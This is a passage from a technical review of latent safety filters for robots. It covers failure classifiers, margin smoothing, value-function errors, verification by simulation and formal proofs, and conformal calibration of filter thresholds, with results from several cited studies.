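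Some failures become visible only long after the robot could have prevented them. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, which is correct by the definition of failure. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but it has to learn to predict the failure 14 steps ahead. In their later work on barrier functions, Nakamura and colleagues cut imagined sequences off after 8 steps, so no single sequence would cover all 14 steps.

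A late label does less harm if the failure lasts. Spilled Skittles stay on the table, so the classifier can miss the first few frames and still detect the spill. If it misses a car clipping the corner of an obstacle, it can't detect the collision from later frames. More careful labelling doesn't help if the cameras can't show the failure at all, as with the hot wax.

The classifier is trained on encoded real images but applied to predicted latent states during value function training. The hinge loss doesn't determine its output between the safe and failed training examples. A world model that averages over two outcomes can predict a state halfway between "spilled" and "not spilled", where the classifier's sign is arbitrary. The prediction test by Kim and colleagues covers this case, but a poor score can come from errors in either the world model or the classifier.

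### Learning about failures that nobody recorded

People usually stop a robot before it crashes, so the recordings end in states that look safe but would have led to a crash. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, studied this problem on 17 simulated tasks after removing all unsafe data from the recordings. FISOR, an existing method that learns a safety value function from recordings, exceeded the safety limit on all 17 tasks.

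PROCO uses a language model to write a program that labels failures, based on a natural-language description of the safety constraint. The prompt specifies a stricter rule than the constraint itself. To check the program, PROCO uses 100 failed examples per task. The program should flag all of them but only a limited share of the safe recordings. A learned dynamics model then generates sequences that run into failures, and the value function is trained on these.

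With PROCO, FISOR met the safety limit on 15 of the 17 tasks. Its average normalised cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, but its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. The limit is a normalised cost of 1, so a policy that meets it may still violate the constraint sometimes.

The trolley shows why strict labels help. The classifier can also mark positions 8 and 9 as failures without rejecting any safe position, because the trolley can't avoid failure from either one. Positions 4 to 9 then keep their negative values even if the classifier misses position 10. Xue and colleagues add that a strict rule leaves fewer steps between the point of no return and the first labelled failure, so the dynamics model has less time to build up errors. But if the rule is so strict that it marks position 3, the trolley can no longer reach the siding without a false alarm.

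The programs for these tasks read named state variables, such as positions and speeds, but a latent state has no named variables. Xue and colleagues leave image-based tasks to future work.

### Smoothing the margin

Barrier-type filters need a more informative margin than the switching rule does, because they have to find the smallest change to an action that keeps the value from falling too fast. With a classifier as the margin, the value function saturates, giving nearly all actions similarly high values until failure is close. The filter then can't use those values to determine which small change would help.

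Nakamura and colleagues prove that the steepness of the discounted value function is at most a constant times the steepness of the margin. This bound is essentially the formula for L given earlier. It shows that a smooth margin is enough to make the value function smooth, but not that a smooth margin is necessary, as they conclude. The theorem also requires γL_f < 1. With their discount factor of 0.995, L_f would have to be below 1.005, but it is about 1.05 for their simulated car. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in latent spaces either, so the main evidence for smoothing is their experiments.

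Their method, LatentCBF, uses the same yes-or-no labels but a different loss:

λ₁ · (average ℓ over failed examples − average ℓ over safe examples) + λ₂ · average of (‖∇ℓ‖ − β)² + λ₃ · (hinge loss with δ = 0)

The first term pushes the two groups apart. The second, a gradient penalty, pulls the slope of ℓ towards a chosen value β at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. Adding a constant to ℓ changes neither term, so the hinge loss has to make ℓ cross zero in the right place. The margin now has a scale, but it measures distance in latent space, which has no physical unit.

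In the simulation with two obstacles, the largest single-step change in the margin fell from 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score for detecting safe states, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.981 to 0.991. But the underlying error rates imply that the smoother classifier raised fewer false alarms while missing about 7% of the failed states, up from about 5%, which is arguably worse for a safety filter.

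The car still avoided collisions in 97% of runs with either filter based on the ordinary classifier and in 100% with either filter based on the smooth margin, compared with 41% without a filter. When the barrier-type filter with the smooth margin stepped in, it changed the turn rate by 1.1 on average, 45% less than the switching filter with the same margin. The barrier-type filter with the ordinary classifier changed it by 1.3, so smoothing alone reduced the change by about 15%.

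LatentCBF also trains the value function differently, with half of the imagined sequences following the task policy instead of the safety policy. This is because a barrier-type filter has to judge actions close to those the task policy proposes. When Nakamura and colleagues left out the task-policy sequences, the real robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

They then ran 60 trials per method with the Skittles bag, 20 from each of three starting positions. A stall is a trial in which the robot spilled nothing but never lifted the bag.

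| Filter | Spill | Stall | Safe lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier-type, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier-type, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Smoothing made the filter more useful but not measurably safer, because nothing spilled with any of the filters. If the 60 trials are treated as independent, the spill rate is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence.

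### A good classifier does not guarantee a good filter

The quality of the classifier also depends on the encoder. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared encoders pretrained on large image collections with encoders trained for the task itself, in four simulated environments. They trained the classifiers with the hinge loss and a gradient penalty. They then measured how well each classifier's output correlated with the true distance to failure, or with the failure label where the simulator gave no distance.

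Correlations varied more between environments than between encoders. They were above 0.9 for a Dubins car seen from above. For a car following another through simulated city traffic, DINOv2 with one summary vector per image reached 0.24 with its weights fixed and 0.60 after further training. Correlation does not measure where the output crosses zero, because adding a constant to every output leaves the correlation unchanged, even if the classifier then labels every failure as safe.

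Tabbara and colleagues conclude that a good classifier doesn't necessarily make a good filter. The clearest evidence comes from a humanoid robot that has to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl. After further training, the classifier based on ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.45 for the one based on the DINOv2 summary vector. Yet the robot touched the bowl for 5.30 steps per episode with the ResNet filter, 0.42 with the DINOv2 filter and 4.98 with no filter.

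The humanoid task is also the only one of the three filter tests in which the value function learned from the classifier. In the other two, the simulator supplied the true distance, so classifier errors couldn't affect the filter. Those tests compare how well each encoder supports value learning.

Training the encoder further together with the value function reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. But it also changes the latent states, so the existing dynamics model no longer fits them. Instead of retraining the model, the researchers used a network that scores the proposed action directly.

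### Failures defined by an image

A classifier also fixes the definition of failure before the robot starts work. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user define a failure with a picture while the robot is in use. The margin is

ℓ(z) = c − similarity between z and the failure image

so the failure set contains every state whose similarity to the picture is above the threshold c. The value function receives the picture as an extra input and trains with random recorded images in that role.

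Raw latent states were a poor basis for measuring similarity. In a test with a Dubins car and 50 failure images, the filter judged 48% of unsafe states safe. Adding a small network, trained on the car's true positions to make similarity follow physical distance, reduced this share to 8.2%. With this network, the method needs far more detailed labels than yes or no.

A continuous margin did not get the sign right more often than a classifier did. For a single fixed obstacle, the filter with an ordinary classifier classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8.0% for the filter with the similarity margin. The similarity margin's advantage is flexibility, which Agrawal and colleagues tested with a real arm that swept sweets across a table. They trained three ordinary filters, one for each of three forbidden regions. When the user's picture showed a region between two of these, AnySafe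 recognised it but none of the three ordinary filters did.

To set c, the researchers used conformal prediction with 3,000 held-out images of the car. They treated two images as showing the same failure if the car's positions were within 0.5 m of each other. They sorted these pairs by similarity and chose c low enough that a new same-failure pair's similarity would exceed it with at least 99.5% probability. With 999 pairs, for example, c would be the fifth-lowest similarity. The guarantee assumes that the pairs are exchangeable, which may be only approximately true because many of them share an image.

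Calibrating with a different distance changes the size of the failure set. For distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, including a small extra margin that the researchers added. But the filter classified a larger share of unsafe states as safe with the smaller failure sets, at 14.5% for 0.3 m and 11.1% for 0.4 m.

The guarantee covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the value function. This would be exact if the value function were exact, because shifting the margin by a constant shifts the value by the same constant. In the test, the threshold was set to limit missed failures to 0.5%, but the value function still misjudged 8.2% of unsafe states. Calibrating the filter's final decision instead would also account for later errors, such as those in the value function. Mootz and colleagues point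 out that their bound on accepted hazards then holds even if the classifier is poorly trained, although such a filter typically refuses more safe actions.

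## Errors of the learned value function and how they are verified

Even if the world model and failure classifier were perfect, the safety value function would still contain errors, because training leaves some Bellman residual. Researchers can study these errors separately by training value functions for systems whose physics they know exactly.

### Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

The equation takes a maximum over actions, which turns random errors into an upward bias. Suppose ten actions are available in some state and each has a true value of −0.1, so failure is unavoidable. The network's ten estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.154, so the expected maximum is about +0.05. The state looks safe whenever at least one estimate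 is positive, which happens with a probability of 82%.

Errors in the dynamics model cause a similar bias towards judging unsafe states safe. In the value function, this bias can also grow during training, because the inflated maximum becomes the training target for the state one step earlier. If that state also has ten actions, with new errors of the same size, its maximum averages about +0.21. The margin caps this growth, which limits the error in states close to a failure but does little where failure is unavoidable and the margin is still high.

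The bias is smaller with fewer actions. With the Dubins car's three actions, the expected maximum in the same example is about −0.02. A robot arm has infinitely many actions, and the network that proposes its safe actions searches for the highest score, so it tends to find actions that the value function scores too high.

A common remedy is to use one network to choose the action and another to score it. If the networks' errors are independent, the chosen action's score averages −0.1, which is the correct value. Nakamura and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind for the car, but its second network is a delayed copy of the first, so the two share some errors and part of the bias remains. Their algorithm for the arm doesn't separate choosing from scoring.

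### The car compared with a grid solution

Nakamura and colleagues checked the two value functions described earlier, one trained on the Dubins car's true state and one on images, against a grid solution that they treat as the truth. This check was possible because the car has only three state variables. They report the errors as shares of all states. Since about 22% of the states are truly unsafe, one can also calculate the share of unsafe states that each function misses.

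| | Trained on true states | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| False safe, share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False safe, share of unsafe states | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| False unsafe, share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| False unsafe, share of safe states | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Starts that the safety policy kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The value function in the first column used neither a world model nor a classifier, so its errors come from the learning algorithm alone. Even in this small problem, the value function marked one unsafe state in 20 as safe.

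Nakamura and colleagues attribute any loss of quality in the second column to the world model, since both value functions came from the same algorithm with the same settings. This is fair if "world model" includes the classifier. But it doesn't show that the algorithm caused 1.9 points of the second function's 2.4% total error and the world model the other 0.5. The second network had 544 inputs instead of three and learned from a classifier's output instead of a smooth margin, so its own training error may have been larger or smaller than the first network's.

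Errors can also cancel each other. A classifier that slightly overestimates the obstacle's size lowers the values around it, which corrects some false-safe states and creates new false-unsafe ones. The table shows this pattern, although the researchers didn't test whether the classifier caused it. The lower false-safe rate is therefore not evidence that learning from images is safer in general.

The 4 and 10 crashes in the last row come from errors in the safety policies, since the exact controller had no crashes. If each of the 14 crashes had been equally likely to happen under either policy, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the difference between the policies may be due to chance.

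### When news of a failure travels too slowly

A value function can be badly wrong even when there is no choice of action to make it optimistic. Chen and colleagues, who developed the multi-step method λ-Reachability, measured this for humanoid robots that follow a fixed walking policy. They computed the margin from the robot's height and posture and, in one task, from its distance to moving obstacles. They trained the value function on simulated runs in which the robot was disturbed at the start. The experiment used no world model or learned classifier.

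The table gives the false-safe rate, which is the share of states marked safe among those from which the robot went on to fail. The second row is λ-Reachability with λ = 0, which looks only one step ahead but doesn't use the discount factor γ. The last row is a network trained directly on how each run ended.

| | Flat ground | Rough ground | Obstacles | Real robot, flat ground | Real robot, obstacles |
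|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |
| One step, λ = 0 | 47.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 54.0% |
| Many steps, λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |

In simulation, the ordinary one-step method missed about half or more of the doomed states. The same network got nearly all of them right when it learned from outcomes, so the network wasn't the problem. Discounting wasn't the main cause either, because the one-step method did almost as badly without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to how slowly one-step updates pass information about a failure back to earlier states. They trained for only 2,000 updates, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

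The learned values were wrong in size as well as sign. On flat ground in simulation, their mean squared error was 1.04 with the one-step discounted method and 0.09 with the multi-step method (λ = 0.99). The one-step method used only 22% of the available warning time before a fall, while the multi-step method used almost all of it.

Latent safety filters also use one-step updates, so they can have the same problem. In the Dubins car's small arena, a failure is never many steps away, which may be why the one-step method worked well there. A long household task is more like the humanoid's situation.

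The value functions for the real robot were trained in simulation. On the robot, even the network trained on outcomes classified at least a fifth of the doomed states as safe. On flat ground, the multi-step method's false-safe rate rose from 0.2% in simulation to 20.3% on the robot. Chen and colleagues suggest noisy sensor readings as one cause. All these rates depend on the assumption that a robot that finishes a run safely would have stayed safe afterwards.

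### Simulating the policy and raising the threshold

For most systems there is no exact solution to compare with. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, developed a check that needs only a simulator. They applied it to DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the safety Bellman equation for known dynamics. The check itself works for any learned value function and safety policy:

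1. Draw N random starting states from those whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round there is no threshold, so the draw covers the whole state space.
2. Simulate the safety policy from each start, and record which runs fail within a fixed time.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed starts and return to the first step with new random states.
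4. Stop when all N runs succeed.

For example, if the failed starts in the first round had learned values of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.25, the new threshold would be 0.25. Lin and Bansal found that three or four rounds were enough.

The check covers errors in both the value and the policy because it counts every failed run, whatever the cause. If the learned policy keeps the system safe from some starting state, the best possible policy would too, so a successful run shows that the state is safe. The learned policy may also crash from a state where a better policy would not. The check counts this as a failure, which is appropriate because the filter would hand control to the learned policy.

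The number of simulations comes from scenario optimisation, a method for drawing conclusions about infinitely many cases from a random sample. Let p be the largest acceptable share of unsafe states above the final threshold, and let β be the acceptable probability of having drawn a misleading sample. Then

N ≥ (2/p) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

For p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 2,000 × (36.84 + 1), or 75,683 after rounding up. If more than 0.1% of the states above the threshold led to failure, 75,683 runs without a single failure would be almost impossible. N grows slowly as β shrinks, because β enters only through a logarithm. At 95% confidence, N would still be 7,992. But dividing p by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten.

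The limit p applies to the unsafe share of the safe set's volume, not to the unsafe share of the states the robot visits. The second share can be much larger, because a safety filter lets the task policy run until the value falls to the threshold. Suppose all the unsafe states lie in a thin layer just above the threshold that makes up 1% of the set's volume. If 0.1% of the whole set is unsafe, then 10% of the layer is unsafe, and a robot whose task keeps pushing it towards danger may spend much of its time in that layer.

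Lin and Bansal first tested the check on a Dubins car whose value function they had deliberately trained for too short a time. The threshold rose to 0.37 in four rounds, and about three in a million new states above it led to failure. With proper training, the threshold was −0.0016, so the check slightly enlarged the safe set. They also tested a system with nine state variables, in which three cars must avoid each other. The check removed 26% of the learned safe set, and about five in a million of the remaining starts failed. A rocket-landing task with six state variables had the same failure rate after the correction.

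A single threshold for all states can exclude much of the safe set. In the example with the badly trained value function, the errors clustered around one heading, but the threshold rose for every heading. Lin and Bansal then trained another network to predict where the errors were large, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions, and set a threshold for each group, which made the resulting safe set 35% larger. The extra network doesn't have to be accurate, because each group is verified separately.

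Even within a group, a single outlying failure at a high learned value can rule out a large region. Lin and Bansal's later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), uses conformal prediction, which also sets a threshold from a sample but can leave some failures above it. Allowing these failures requires a larger sample or a weaker claim. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs would fail, one needs 299 runs if none in the sample may fail, 473 if one may fail and 1,049 if five may fail.

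### Proofs that cover every state

Verification by random sampling always leaves a small share of states unaccounted for. A deterministic proof has to bound the residual at every point of a region, and then bound the error in the value that a residual of that size can cause.

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, does both for a related problem, bringing a system to rest at the lowest total cost. If the residual at every point is at most a given fraction of the cost incurred there, the learned value is wrong by at most the same fraction. This is because the error is the residual added up along a trajectory and the value is the cost added up along it, so a limit on the ratio of residual to cost at every moment also limits the ratio of their totals.

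A uniform limit on the residual does not limit its sum over infinite time. Liu constructs a one-dimensional system in which the residual is arbitrarily small everywhere but the sum is infinite. The division by 1 − γ in the bound on the safety value reflects a similar danger. Liu's solution, which measures the residual against an accumulating cost, isn't available for a safety value, because that value is the lowest margin on a trajectory and has no such cost.

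Liu applied the result to a pendulum with two state variables and a network with 400 hidden units. Liu used α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over whole regions, to prove that the residual was at most 0.022% of the running cost. The learned value is therefore within 0.022% of the true one throughout the verified region, and the resulting controller's total cost is at most about 0.044% above the lowest possible. The proof took 132 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. With 800 hidden units, the bound fell to 0.014%, but the proof took 654 seconds. Liu says verification remains challenging in higher dimensions.

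In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) relate the training loss to the accuracy of the learned safe set, then use an SMT solver to bound the residual over the whole region. An SMT solver is a program that tries to prove that a formula holds for all values of its variables or to find values that violate it. If it finds a counterexample, the network trains on it and the solver checks again. This method covers every state in the region instead of a sample, but it needs the system's equations.

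### Learning values that err on the safe side

Because false-safe errors are the dangerous ones, Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train a function W that is meant to be too low wherever it is wrong. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- W never exceeds the margin ℓ.
- Wherever W is non-negative, some action keeps it from falling as time passes.

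Any function W that satisfies both conditions marks only truly safe states as safe, for the same reason the exact value function does. A very negative constant also satisfies them but marks no state as safe, so training pushes W as high as possible while penalising violations of the second condition.

The network's design satisfies the first condition, apart from a slight smoothing of the margin, because it computes the margin directly and subtracts a correction that can't be negative. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same structure, which keeps every obstacle the robot has represented out of the predicted safe set, however poorly the network learned the correction. The structure doesn't guarantee that the rest of the unsafe set is excluded, so the car 0.9 m from the obstacle, which can no longer avoid a collision,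 could still get a positive value. One of Derajić's methods produced candidate barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

Jang and Xiao also prove that fitting the exact equation can lead to overestimates of safety. In continuous time and without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except on a set with zero volume, such as a crease where the slope changes abruptly, is never below the true value. Random training states almost never land exactly on a crease, so a network can overestimate safety even with practically no training loss. The result doesn't carry over directly to the discounted equation in latent safety filters, which works in discrete time and has only one solution.

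On five sets of test scenes with a Dubins car, a network trained only on the exact equation missed 0.69% of the true safe set. It also marked some unsafe states as safe, and its collision rate reached 0.14%. The conservative version of the network missed slightly more of the safe set (0.89%), but it marked no unsafe states as safe and had no collisions.

In the main experiments, the dynamics are known, the obstacles are round, and a state counts as safe if the robot can avoid them for one second. The network handles up to six nearby obstacles, and if there are more, it merges them into larger ones. In nine kinds of scene that needed no merging, it recovered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the car's true safe set, without collisions or false-safe states beyond the accuracy of the grid solution. In one cluttered scene, it marked 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All of these points involved merged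 obstacles larger than any in training, and a simple range check could identify them.

Jang and Xiao also used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a grid solution. Collisions occurred in 0.01% of runs with few obstacles, 0.13% with many and 0.02% in a large room. With many obstacles, the network identified only 86% of the states that a search over about 1,000 control sequences had shown to be safe.

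The network still violated the second condition in about 0.08% of two million test configurations, and the paper states that "No formal soundness is asserted." The errors tend to be cautious because training encourages caution, but nothing rules out an error that overestimates safety.

The quadrotor also shows that a poor safety policy can greatly shrink the set of states verified as safe. Jang and Xiao trained DeepReach separately on two large rooms. At least 99.3% of the states it marked as safe were safe, but its own policy crashed from 13% of them. After they applied Lin and Bansal's correction, only 4% of states were above the threshold, compared with 78% for the conservative network. The value function had identified the safe states well, but the threshold had to exclude nearly all of them because the policy couldn't reliably keep the quadrotor safe.

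### Verification inside a learned world model

All of these checks compare the network with something engineers already trust. Lin and Bansal's method requires a simulator, and the other methods require equations of motion or solutions computed from them. A latent safety filter has neither. Engineers could use its world model as the simulator, but the result would then apply to the world model and not necessarily to the robot.

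The model of the cart without brakes predicts that the cart stands still. When the cart starts in front of the wall, all 75,683 imagined runs therefore succeed, and the check ends in the first round with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. The real cart hits the wall every time. A classifier that misses a spill has the same effect, because the run then counts as a success.

The starting states would also have to come from encoded recordings, as in training. The limit p would apply to situations like the recorded ones, and few of those may be dangerous. The runs would have to be long enough for failures to appear, which may take more steps than the world model can predict reliably. Deterministic proofs would be even harder to obtain, because the latent state for the Skittles bag has 98,304 numbers per picture, while Liu's pendulum has two state variables.

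Checking a value function inside the world model can still expose the solver's errors at no risk to the robot. But in the earlier numerical example, even a perfect solver would lower the bound on the value error only from 0.28 to 0.23 at γ = 0.9.

Running the check on the real robot would cover all three errors at once. But at one minute per lift, a single round of 75,683 runs would take 53 days without a break. The first round would also deliberately include starting states from which the robot spills the bag.

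## Setting the filter's threshold from held-out failures

The bound on the safety value requires the largest error of every learned part, and nobody can measure these errors for a robot that works from camera images. Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold without measuring them. Engineers collect unsafe actions that were not used in training, score them with the finished filter, and set the threshold above nearly all of the scores. Under one assumption about the data, this limits the probability that the filter allows the next unsafe action.

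### A threshold from nine scores

Suppose a filter scores every proposed action, with higher scores for safer actions, and accepts those above a threshold. Nine held-out unsafe actions have these scores:

−0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.5

Now the task policy proposes a tenth unsafe action. If nothing distinguishes it from the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. With the threshold at 0.2, the filter accepts the action only if its score comes first or second, which has a probability of 2/10. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter accepts it only if its score comes first, which has a probability of 1/10.

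For n held-out unsafe actions and a permitted probability δ of accepting an unsafe action, the threshold is the k-th highest score among them, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. A new unsafe action scores above the threshold with a probability of at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. If k is zero, no threshold is high enough and the filter has to reject every action. A usable threshold therefore requires n ≥ 1/δ − 1, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The minimum is nine unsafe actions for δ = 0.1 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

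The argument assumes that the ten scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent. The condition fails if the nine actions involve bags of Skittles and the tenth involves a bag of M&Ms.

With fewer held-out failures, the filter refuses more safe actions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a rule based only on the ranking of scores must refuse at least a fraction 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe cases. With n = 50 failures and δ = 0.01, this is 49%.

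### Why the separate errors drop out

The argument doesn't require an accurate score. The world model may be biased, the classifier may miss small spills and the value function may have a large residual. These errors also affect the scores of the held-out failures, so a filter that rates unsafe actions too highly gets a higher threshold. The score's scale can also be arbitrary, because the threshold scales with it.

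In one experiment by Luo and colleagues, a network estimates whether a robot's grip on an object will hold, and a warning system uses those estimates to flag grasps that will fail. With δ = 0.05, the system missed 5% of the failing grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of the good ones. To test the effect of a bad score, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. The share of missed failures stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95% of the good grasps. Random numbers can't distinguish good grasps from bad ones, so a rule that flags 95% of the bad grasps also flags about 95% of the good ones.

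The bound covers only what the calibration labels count as unsafe, so it doesn't apply to kinds of spill that the labellers overlooked.

### The one-step theorem

Mootz and colleagues derive a statement about the state that the system reaches. Their recoverable set depends on a fixed backup policy, such as braking. An action is unsafe if it takes the system to a state from which this backup can no longer prevent a failure, even if a better policy could. For a system that is in the recoverable set when the task policy proposes an action, their theorem has two parts:

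- The filter accepts an unsafe action with a probability of at most δ.
- If the backup acts whenever the filter refuses, the system leaves the recoverable set in this step with a probability of at most δ.

The second part follows from the first. If the backup can save the system from its current state, it can still do so after its first step, because the remaining steps are the same. A refusal therefore never takes the system out of the recoverable set, so only an accepted unsafe action can.

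The theorem has seven assumptions, and most of them concern something other than the accuracy of a learned part.

| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes the encoder or the score after seeing the calibration failures | Encoder, dynamics model, failure classifier and value function, as far as the score uses them |
| The score of a new unsafe action is exchangeable with the calibration scores | The task policy that proposes the actions, and the environment |
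| There are at least 1/δ − 1 calibration failures | The data |
| The labels correctly record whether the backup prevents a failure | The data, or the failure classifier if it supplies the labels |
| The system is in the recoverable set when the task policy proposes the action | The starting state and all earlier decisions of the filter |
| The same action in the same state always has the same result | The real system, not the world model |
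| The backup always does the same thing in the same state, and the states in which it ends a rescue are ones where it can stay safe forever | The safety policy, and the encoder if that policy acts on latent states |

The first part of the theorem needs only the first five assumptions. The last two are about the backup and are easy to justify when the backup is simple. In the experiments of Mootz and colleagues, the backup is to brake a ball for ten actions. After braking, the ball stood still and touched nothing in all 2,500 runs they checked. A latent safety filter usually uses a learned safety policy as its backup, and someone would have to show that this policy keeps the real robot safe. Otherwise, the theorem implies only that the filter rarely accepts an unsafe action, not that refusing the action helps.

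The second part is often pessimistic, because it allows for a task policy that proposes only unsafe actions. In Mootz and colleagues' recordings, about 17% of actions were unsafe. At that rate, δ = 0.02 would limit the risk per step to about 0.3%.

### The guarantee is an average over calibration sets

The probability δ is taken over random draws of both the new action and the calibration failures. A finished filter has one threshold, set from one set of failures, so its miss rate (the share of unsafe actions it accepts) is fixed but unknown. If the calibration set happens to contain only actions that the filter scores low, the threshold will be too low and the miss rate will be above δ.

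Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the miss rate for independent scores. With 99 failures and δ = 0.01, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. The miss rate exceeds a value p if none of the 99 scores falls in the top fraction p of the score distribution, which has probability (1 − p)^99. It therefore exceeds 1% for about 37% of calibration sets and 3% for about 5%. With more failures, the miss rate is less likely to be far from δ. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with 598 failures and δ = 0.02, for which the miss rate exceeds about 2.8% for 5% of calibration sets.

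A claim about the finished filter itself needs more failures. If the threshold is the highest held-out score, 299 failures are enough to show a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, the same as the number of failure-free runs that a 1% limit requires. Luo and colleagues estimate that the number grows with 1/δ², which would mean about 15,000 failures for the same claim, but their estimate comes from a general inequality that is far from tight for small rates.

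Failures used for calibration usually can't also be used for training. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an exception, a nearest-neighbour method that uses the same failures for both. With 25 unsafe quadcopter flights, this method can enforce a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. A standard classifier that had to set aside 10 of those flights for calibration could enforce a miss rate no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%.

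### From one action to a whole episode

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the robot should leave the recoverable set in at most 5% of episodes. The simplest approach divides the 5% equally among the steps, which gives δ = 0.0005 and requires at least 1,999 calibration failures. Having 95% confidence in the finished filter would require 5,990. Even if engineers used all 150 demonstrations of Skittles spills for calibration, the lowest possible δ would be 1/151, which sums to 66% over 100 steps.

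The 1,999 failures must also come from different episodes, or at least from independent situations. Mootz and colleagues took only one unsafe action from each recorded episode, because actions within an episode depend on each other. Seo and colleagues calibrate by trajectory for the same reason, but they use familiar transitions instead of failures, so their bound limits false alarms.

Adding up the probabilities is valid even if misses tend to occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that such clusters matter little to a driver who rarely gets into danger, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. The claim that the probability is at most 0.0005 at every step is doubtful, because the filter's earlier decisions influence which unsafe actions come up later. After a refusal, for example, the robot may have stopped close to a wall, in a position that rarely occurs in the recordings,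 and the task policy proposes its next action from there.

An experiment by Mootz and colleagues shows how much a filter's miss rate can depend on the mix of unsafe actions. In the maze with the randomly placed block, one of their filters accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. If this filter kept the ball away from the walls, and the remaining unsafe proposals mostly involved the block, its miss rate would rise towards 15.3% even with the same threshold. A separate threshold for block collisions could prevent this, but setting it at δ = 0.02 would require at least 49 failures of that kind, and the filter would have to detect when a block is involved.

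There are several ways to correct for such a shift, and all need additional knowledge. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) recalibrate each time the policy changes. A threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, so both methods add an allowance for how much the change can worsen the scores. In the 2025 paper, the allowance is a constant times the largest difference between the two policies. Using it requires knowing the constant, which describes how strongly the outcome reacts to a change in behaviour. For a soft bag, this constant would be as hard to determine as the Lipschitz constant L.

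Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble what the new policy will encounter. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such methods have been held back because these weights are hard to compute, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that a correction exists for every data distribution, but call the most general version "exceedingly impractical to compute". Huriot and colleagues avoid the assumption by adjusting the threshold during operation, but can then bound only a long-run average.

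The problem largely disappears if the episode ends at the first intervention, as in the rice-pouring tests of Kim and colleagues. Their filters accept an action sequence only if its predicted failure probability is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they used 50 recorded spills and collected the failure probability that the model had predicted for the action sequence that caused each one. With a permitted miss rate of 12%, the threshold was the sixth-lowest of these probabilities, which was 0.02 for the filter with only a camera and 0.24 for the one that also had touch.

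Until the filter steps in, the robot does what it would have done without a filter, so the recorded spills still represent the situations it encounters. If the fallback of holding still never spills anything, the robot can spill only when the filter accepts the sequence that causes the spill, so the 12% limits the risk of the whole pour. Both filters had a spill rate of 14% in 50 pours, which is compatible with this limit. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that has to continue its task after an intervention.

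### The overlap measures what a poor latent state costs

Conformal prediction gives a good and a bad filter the same bound, so the quality of the latent state affects how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues looked for a way to measure this effect from recordings with yes-or-no labels. The fiber defect is unsuitable because, with such labels, it equals one whenever any fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state. A neural encoder also almost never produces exactly the same latent state twice, so one can't tell from recordings which states share a fiber.

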